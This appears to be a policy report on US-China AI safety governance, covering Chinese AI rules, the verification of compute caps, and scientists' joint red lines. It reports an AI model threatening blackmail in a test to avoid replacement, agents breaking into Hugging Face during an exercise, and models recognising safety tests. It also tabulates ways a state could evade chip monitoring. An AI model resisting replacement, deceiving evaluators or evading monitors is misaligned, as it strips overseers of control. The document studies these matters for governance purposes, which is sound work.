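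Since August 2023, companies have needed official approval before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

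This is compulsory testing before release, which American federal law does not require, and it shows that Beijing is willing to burden its companies for *anquan*. But the tests mostly concern the content a model produces. The standard also advises developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but sets no test for either. The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a safety exercise, and a Chinese company running a similar exercise would not have needed to register its agents.

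China's labelling rules have a similar emphasis. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden marks in the files' data. This helps people recognise fakes and officials trace rumours, but it would not stop a system from escaping its operators' control.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November 2026 that China still had no general law on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, announced that work on legislation would speed up. If the government feared losing control of AI soon, it would probably have moved faster, though legislators in other countries have been slow too.

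Chinese laboratories have published less about safety than their American rivals. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed international commitments to publish how it would judge severe risks and when it would hold a model back, but it missed the February 2025 deadline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety. Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute's graders gave credit for published policies, which may disadvantage companies that deal with their regulator in private.

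DeepSeek also did badly in a direct test. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that one of the company's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre had an obvious interest in the result, but DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can repeat the test. The models tested are now more than a year old. Xiao (2026) writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have recently begun to stress safety evaluation and responsible deployment in public. It is too early to tell whether their products have changed.

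Open weights are the clearest case in which Beijing has had to choose between caution and influence. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, whatever the model later proves able to do. Schaefer notes in the DigiChina forum that Xi nonetheless repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in Shanghai, and she sees the popularity of Chinese open-source AI as a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Xi may still be sincerely worried about losing control of AI but believe that today's models are too weak for that to happen. Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, summarising the New York Times, says that China has generally regarded AI as manageable and its benefits as greater than its risks.

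On this record, Beijing's concern for control is real and expensive, but until recently it has mostly been about what AI tells Chinese citizens and who can cut off the supply of chips. The measures Wang announced in November would go further. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report, describes the planned standards as among the fullest guidelines yet for preventing loss of control. They would cover models from development to use, with a transition period and trial schemes in which companies would be allowed to make mistakes. Wang also said that developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

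The duty to disclose incidents could matter most to the Americans, because the incident channel depends on it. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. That requirement would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a power company, but not an experiment that went wrong inside a laboratory and stayed there. Whether Beijing would hear of such an experiment depends on the final wording of Wang's rules, particularly whether the duty to disclose covers unreleased models.

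## Could either government check that the other was keeping a promise?

Little of what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far needs checking, because it is easy to see whether a dialogue has taken place. An agreement to limit AI would need a great deal of checking. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has good reason to race even if it fears an accident, and American sceptics already expect that any limit would bind only the US. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that an agreement's political chances can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

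### Why a missile is easier to inspect

Missiles are large, and once destroyed they are gone. Even the difficult cases of the Cold War could be resolved by physical measurement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

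Inspectors have no detector for forbidden software. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for inspecting AI training, points out that a useful model and a criminal one require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Software is also easy to copy, so if a state trains a forbidden model and then deletes it in front of witnesses, they can't tell whether a copy remains on a few disks somewhere else.

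Verification could also expose secrets. Inspectors can simply count missiles, but to check how a developer trained a model they may have to see its data, code and weights, which are what a rival would most like to steal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says a scheme suited to road traffic figures would be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, adds that developers update models rapidly and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

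Inspectors do have one large advantage, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Nearly every verification proposal therefore starts with the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared training and use of AI happen as the state says? Did it comply with the rules? Are the declared data centres being used for anything else? Does the state have data centres that it hasn't declared? A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so answering three of them well is of little use if they can't answer the fourth.

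### Finding the chips

Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres by tracking chips from the factory onwards. Under Shavit's plan, they would monitor production at each factory, follow the chips through packaging and enter each one's serial number and owner in a shared directory. If a batch disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. Inspectors would then ask to see randomly chosen chips, to confirm that the owners still had them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a stricter version, in which states could keep such chips only in factories, data centres, and storage and scrapping sites, or briefly in transit between them.

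A chip directory is mostly record-keeping, and governments could begin soon. But a new directory would miss the chips that companies have already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. American inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, and the quarrel over smuggling shows that Washington can't reliably trace its own exports. Chips could transmit their location, but this needs more research, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that an owner might fake the signal.

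A government can also look for hidden data centres from outside. An Nvidia H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Satellites can already detect the heat, and spies can get electricity grid records. But a determined state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power station. Wasil and colleagues say that detecting AI work from its electricity use is plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

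### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to find out what it is being used for. They could fit power meters to the machines and compare the electricity used with what the declared job should take. A large surplus suggests an undeclared job, but a small one could be measurement error, so this method detects only large violations.

Inspectors could also attach network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Baker and colleagues think taps could reveal a lot, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware around the chips. Encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors unless the owner shared the key. Precise results might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. *Fingerprinting All AI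 Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster that doesn't require a processor both sides trust, but it does not try to solve the problem of hidden clusters.

The most precise evidence would come from the chips. The manufacturer would build in secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would log each job and sign the log with a secret key inside the chip, and inspectors would check the signature. In a more drastic version, the chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence. A related feature, confidential computing, lets inspectors run a test on an encrypted model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

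The suspected state would have the chips in its own buildings, with all the time and equipment it wanted to tamper with them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent, the limiter Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, but miners had fully defeated it by May 2022. Each government would also have to trust chips that its rival's companies might have designed. Baker and colleagues expect current chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

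Re-running samples of a training job depends less on the suspect's chips. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved along the way. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random, repeat the training from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next. They do this on a small cluster of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so the inspectors learn little beyond the result of the check.

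Checking a training transcript takes far less computing than repeating the whole training run, and it catches a developer who lies about the data or the amount of computing used. But two runs of the same training never match exactly, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and researchers have shown how to forge transcripts that pass early versions of the test. Nobody has yet found a version that is provably secure.

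### Asking people

Governments could send inspectors to data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but the visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. Combining short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception would give much more assurance, but is not yet feasible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful because inspectors with enough access can often do without technology that is not yet ready.

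Inspectors have access only as long as the host government consents. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

Either government could also learn of a broken promise from insiders. By Baker and colleagues' count, developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. It is hard to keep that many people quiet. Inspectors could interview staff in private and pay for good information, as American financial regulators do. In 2018 those regulators awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. These programmes are simple to set up, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state. A Chinese engineer who talked to American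 inspectors could be charged with espionage. A government could also limit a secret project to a few people it trusts, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Both countries already spy on each other, which doesn't require the other's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But a government may not be able to prove an accusation without exposing its source. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, Washington kept much of the evidence secret, and the dispute continued until the treaty collapsed in 2019.

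### A cap on a single training run

A limit on the computing power used to train AI models shows how these methods might work together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, would set such a limit. If the two governments capped the training of any single model at 10²⁷ operations (a one followed by 27 zeros), 100,000 H200 chips running at full speed would reach the cap in just under four months, though in practice they would take longer.

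Suppose one state secretly trains a model to twice the cap, using 100,000 of the million chips it has declared. Under Shavit's system, software on every chip records a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It does this at random moments, about once every ten days, so the state can't prepare for it. Each month, inspectors choose chips at random and demand the training transcript for each fingerprint from those chips.

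A randomly chosen chip has a 10% chance of belonging to the illegal run, and a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one fingerprint in the past month. Each inspected chip therefore has a 9.5% chance of exposing the run, and the chance that s chips all fail to expose it is 0.905^s. Once the run has passed the cap, inspecting 24 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching it in the first month. After the second month, the chance that it is still undetected is below 1%, with about two months of the run left.

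The state could use 10,000 chips for ten times as long. Each inspected chip would then be less likely to belong to the run, but inspectors would have ten times as long to find one. Shavit calculates that slowing down would barely help the state avoid detection. He also estimates that about 232 inspectors could police a cap a hundred times lower than this one across 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

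So the arithmetic favors the inspectors, provided that the chips keep accurate records and the directory is complete. A state that wanted to cheat would try to tamper with the records or leave chips out of the directory.

| How the state cheats | What could catch it | Where that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in a secret data centre | Chip directory, satellites, power records, spies | Chips sold before the directory began |
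| Switches off the fingerprints | Physical inspection of random chips for tampering | An attack that leaves no mark |
| Forges a transcript of a smaller, legal run | Re-running random stretches | A forgery good enough to pass |
| Splits one long run into several short ones | A rule that every run starts from random numbers the inspectors can check | Developers often have honest reasons to continue from an older model |
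| Claims that the chips are forecasting the weather | Power and network records, and common sense about what a company needs | Some ordinary scientific computing may look like training |
| Spreads the run across several companies | Treating all the chips in the country as one pool | More chips to sample |

People worry most about a secret data centre, and how much of a threat it poses depends on the size of the cap. A state with 20,000 undeclared chips running at full speed would need about 19 months to reach a cap of 10²⁷ operations and more than three years to reach twice that. With 200,000 chips, it would reach the cap in two months. Inspectors don't have to find every undeclared chip, but they must be confident that the hidden stock is small, and the lower the cap, the smaller that stock has to be.

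Even with perfect inspection, the cap on computing would not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A state could eventually stay under the limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues think that blocking a given capability indefinitely is probably impossible, and that verification would mainly give governments time to prepare defences.

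### Promises about human control

Almost none of these methods would help check the promises the two presidents have made. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people would stay involved in major military operations. Most of the methods are meant to detect thousands of chips, but software that ranks targets or recommends a launch may run on a single server. Wasil and colleagues leave any ban on AI in nuclear systems to future research.

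To check directly whether the United States was keeping the Lima promise, Chinese inspectors would have to read the software of the American nuclear command system, which no president would allow. Even if a president did, the Pentagon could change the software after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need to know whether officers weigh a machine's advice or simply follow it.

The Soviet Union, for example, put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985, according to later accounts. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Most of the world heard about it only in the 1990s. A visitor to the bunker in 1985 could have confirmed that a human was involved, but not whether the officers felt free to refuse.

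The Shenzhen promise is even vaguer. According to TechRadar, the governments have not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. Until they do, inspectors would have no standard to check against. The two militaries could show each other their written procedures or invite observers to exercises, and spies might discover a weapon that breaks the rule. Such evidence could sometimes reveal a breach, but it could hardly ever prove that a government was keeping its promise.

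Governments fairly often make promises that the other side cannot check. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that the United States and China would not aim their nuclear missiles at each other, although neither could check and either could have changed the targets quickly. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no agreed inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In September 2025 Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that such a system could not supply a verification regime that the members have not agreed on.

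The value of a promise like this depends on how badly each side wants to break it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, which is difficult when neither side can see what the other is doing. But neither government gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the other has done. The Lima promise therefore needs little outside enforcement, except perhaps with a government that fears an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter.

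In conventional war, by contrast, a swarm of drones that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a motive to cheat. Neither side can see whether the other is cheating. Commanders will probably rely on the Shenzhen promise far less than on the Lima one.

Both promises still have some use at home, where an official who objects to a plan to automate launch decisions can quote their own president. If the other government hears of such a plan, it has grounds to ask questions.

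### How near is adequate verification?

People who work on verification methods tend to think the obstacles are mostly engineering and money. Amodo, which supports the development of such tools, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is possible to check compliance with rules on AI development. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Wasil and colleagues think some hardware methods could be ready quickly, while others may take several years.

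Research on how to verify such promises has received little funding. For one leading approach, attaching devices to chips to monitor or restrict them, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 Nvidia H100 chips. They also say that most of the problems they list were receiving little or no research in early 2025. Both the optimists' timetable and the claim that the problems can't be solved are therefore largely untested.

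Dong wants to start building verification now, although the usual advice is to restore trust before cooperating. Dong points out that Cold War arms control didn't wait for trust and relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections. But Dong concedes that verification can't remove the politics from AI, because governments will still argue over where to set the limits and who supplies the test data.

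The sceptics include the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a think tank near Washington that doubts Beijing's motives for wanting arms control. It argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology like AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, describes how a joint secretariat could compare chip-use records with chip inventories, but cautions that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

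Congress would be hard to persuade that any of these systems is good enough. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in 1999 rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. That treaty provided for a global network of sensors and on-site inspections, and American and Soviet scientists had shown in 1986 that they could monitor each other's test sites. Opponents argued that very small explosions might still escape detection. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

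Inspectors will never be able to rule out a hidden training run completely. Whether a small chance is acceptable depends on what one hidden run could achieve. If it would bring a few months' advantage, a system that catches most cheating within weeks is probably good enough, because the other side would have time to respond. But if the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, as some in Washington believe, even a 1% chance of missing a hidden run would look intolerable, and better meters and chips would not persuade a senator who holds that view to support an agreement.

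## What do researchers in the two countries agree on, and where do they part?

In 2023, before the two governments had held any talks on AI, scientists from the United States and China signed joint warnings about it. They have since agreed on much more than officials have, including a list of things that no AI system should be able to do. They disagree more about whether AI is advancing too fast and about who should decide.

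### Four meetings of scientists

Most of the joint texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 talks. The series began when four computer scientists invited colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

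| Meeting | From Chinese institutions | From American institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 (signatories) | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Ed Felten, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adam Gleave |
| Beijing, March 2024 (signatories) | The same four, with Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning | Russell, Song, Hadfield-Menell, Gleave |
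| Venice, September 2024 (signatories) | The Oxford four, with Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Russell, Song, Gleave, Gillian Hadfield, Sam Bowman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Dan Baer, Dawn Nakagawa |
| Shanghai, July 2025 (leading participants) | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen | Russell, Hadfield |

The table leaves out the organisers' staff and people who work elsewhere, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who both work in Canada. They are the most famous Western signatories apart from Russell.

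The Chinese signatories are closer to industry than the Americans. Zhang Peng is the founder and chief executive of Zhipu, Tang Jie is its chief scientist, and Li Hang is head of research at ByteDance. Across the first three meetings, Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only signatory from an American frontier developer. The Chinese signatories also include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

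Just before Britain's first AI Safety Summit, the scientists at Ditchley Park asked governments to make developers register their most capable models and submit to independent audits. They also wanted red lines, and a developer whose system crossed one would have to shut down the system and every copy of it. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. As of July 2026, the organisers had listed no meeting for that year.

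### Five red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wrote down what the red lines should be:

- *Copying or improving itself.* No AI system should be able to do either without people's explicit approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as improvement.
- *Seeking power.* No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
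- *Helping to make weapons.* No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- *Cyberattacks.* No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception.* No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross one of the other four lines, or able to.

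Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross these lines. Governments would register large training runs, and countries whose rules fell short of a common standard would lose access to global markets. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers.

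Three of the lines, on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception, forbid an ability even if the system never uses it, which is much stricter than forbidding the act. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) that some models had already shown they could carry out attacks on their own. If he is right, developers may have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much damage a model must be able to cause. The signatories gave no figure for "serious" losses, and words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are also open to interpretation.

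The first red line, which bars AI systems from improving themselves without human approval and assistance, now causes the most trouble. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which collects remarks by Chinese developers, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although its chief executive signed the red lines in 2024. Zhipu could still respect the first one if people approved and assisted each step, but "fully self-training" would not usually mean that. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American laboratories are moving in the same direction, and they never signed up to the red lines, apart from Bowman's signature in Venice, where the signatories invoked them.

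### What they asked for in Venice and Shanghai

In Venice, the scientists discussed the institutions that would enforce such limits. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), calls on states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

The first is emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to domestic AI incidents, and these authorities would jointly draw up a global contingency plan. An international body would get states to adopt a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents and agreeing on tripwires, which are warning signs that call for a response. The incident channel would be a small part of this.

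The signatories called the second a safety assurance framework. Suppose the red line is a model that can copy itself to other computers unaided. An early-warning threshold would be set lower, perhaps at a model that can manage half the steps. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the threshold, but for a model above it they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with numbers, that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Engineers already write such cases for nuclear plants. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it, and monitoring would continue after release.

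The third request is for research into verification, so that states could check developers' safety claims and eventually each other's. The signatories disagreed, or at least changed their minds, about how much funding to ask for. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema Magazine, set a target for the research funds of a third of all spending on AI research and development, while another copy has only "a significant fraction".

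Twelve people from Chinese institutions, including Zhipu's chief scientist, signed a long text that includes a power for states to hold up training, though the provision is easy to miss. They did not ask for AI as a whole to slow down, but a state that used this power would delay particular models, possibly for a long time.

When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they had new evidence about deception. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that in a test set in a fictional company, its model Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that states could verify,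 with an international body to coordinate standards, and asked researchers to develop systems that are safe by design instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

Chinese scientists outside the dialogues have asked for something similar. He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a Shanghai forum in autumn 2026 that developers should build trustworthiness into the whole process, partly through formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software does what its designers intended. Nobody yet knows how to prove such things about a frontier model, so this part of the agreement is about what to research and cannot bind anyone now.

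### Larger groups, milder texts

A larger and more varied group met in Singapore in April 2025. Over 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang were among its co-authors. The Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that competitors could share without losing much, such as methods of verification, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information. The Consensus, which had a second edition in July 2026, is a research agenda and does not require its signatories to change what they do.

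The International AI Safety Report, which summarises evidence, is more authoritative but recommends even less. Over 100 experts wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to advise them, but the writers decided the final content. In a commentary on the report, Fattahi (2026) highlights the finding that models are learning to tell a safety test from real use. Equitable Futures' blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* claims that the American government refused to back this edition, while China's backed it. American scientists took part either way, so Washington's refusal would not mean that they disagreed with the findings.

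The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members that February, two of them American and two Chinese, over US objections. The panel's terms of reference exclude military AI and allow it to describe the evidence but not to prescribe policy. Scientists can accept its figures on computing power, which Tanner and colleagues cite, without taking a view on what the two governments should do.

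The texts get milder as the group gets larger. A few dozen people who had met before could agree on red lines and on the power to stop a training run. When there were 100 authors, or when governments chose the members, they could agree only on research priorities and findings.

### Scientists who have asked for a stop

Some Chinese scientists have supported measures that go beyond red lines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that experts in mainland China and Hong Kong had joined the call, warning that the pace was "too fast". In May 2024 Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang argued in *Science*, with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others, that governments must be prepared to halt the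 development of exceptionally capable systems that show worrying abilities.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, as did Russell, Bengio and Hinton. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first when he discussed the statement with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with an editor's note that the views are not necessarily China Daily's. State media probably would not have run the interview if the subject were forbidden, so Chinese scientists can evidently call for restraint in public, at least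 over systems that do not exist yet.

### The argument in Hong Kong

The disagreement over today's AI came into the open at the end of 2026. On 30 November Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both published essays on the pace of AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that Amodei wants American legislators to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

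- Developers would assess risks before they release a new frontier model, and also when they start training it and start using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or third parties it approves, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
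- After a large jump in ability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or use.

Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither practical nor desirable, and wants companies to slow to a speed at which they can proceed safely. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and is trying out a 14-day version of the wait. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed too, "at a real competitive cost".

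Two days later, senior Chinese advisers discussed the essays on a panel at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold AI back over various concerns. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

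The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Gong said that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Amodei (2026) makes almost the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Both conclude that the danger depends on how people build AI, and both want incident reporting to be compulsory.

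Amodei's waiting period is also selective, because it would mostly slow AI that improves itself very fast. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to develop each generation of model. A 90-day wait, with no useful work done in the meantime, would stretch the cycle to 15 months and cut the pace by a fifth. If AI did most of the work and a new generation took one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three-quarters. Gao's test might catch some of the same systems, but Gao would presumably allow a model to help build its successor if it did not change its own goals.

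Gong's aviation comparison supports stronger regulation than he seems to want. Regulators must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, however much airlines want it. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators, not market forces, took the type out of service. China's regulator grounded it before America's did, and American regulators then kept it grounded for 20 months. Gong's answer also doesn't address Amodei and Altman's worry about the market, because they blame competition for the speed of AI development.

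The panel did take recursive self-improvement seriously. Its chair, Xue Lan, said the process had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He warned that companies might not know in advance when one of their models would cross the limits set for it. This is a problem for Gao's approach as well as for the laboratories, because a regulator cannot single out dangerous systems that even their developers don't recognise in time. A waiting period is one answer, as it gives people time to examine a new model before it has done much.

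The Chinese speakers also had political reasons to distrust Amodei. In his September essay he had written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, and American officials did so two months later. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes how Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) concluded that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aim to contain China. A Chinese scientist could therefore accept all five of Amodei's principles and still not want to be seen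 agreeing with him.

On the record so far, the common ground and the disputes look like this:

| Question | Common ground | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | The five limits signed in Beijing | Where exactly each line falls, and how to tell that a model is near it |
| Testing | Independent tests before release, and monitoring afterwards | Whose tests and standards to use |
| Incident reports | Compulsory reporting | How serious an incident has to be |
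| Stopping a particular dangerous system | Support in the Venice statement, and in Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their goals | What would trigger a stop, and whether it could apply during training |
| Slowing AI in general | None | Amodei and Altman are in favour, Gao and Gong against |
| Who decides | Company chiefs should not decide alone | An American agency, an international body, or the market |

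Of the topics in the table, incident reporting is the most promising for the two governments, because they have already agreed to create a channel for it. But scientists cannot yet tell them which incidents to report. In September Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, called the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents quite shocking. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he said that the world could not rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves. He welcomed the channel but said that experts were still working out how serious an accident had to be before one country should notify another.

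### Whom do the signatories speak for?

Forty-seven people signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements, and 11 signed all three. Seventeen of the 47 worked at Chinese institutions, nine of them at Tsinghua University or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Neither Gao nor Gong is among the signatories. The organisers invited people who were willing to discuss extreme risks, so the statements show that eminent scientists in both countries hold these views, but not how common the views are.

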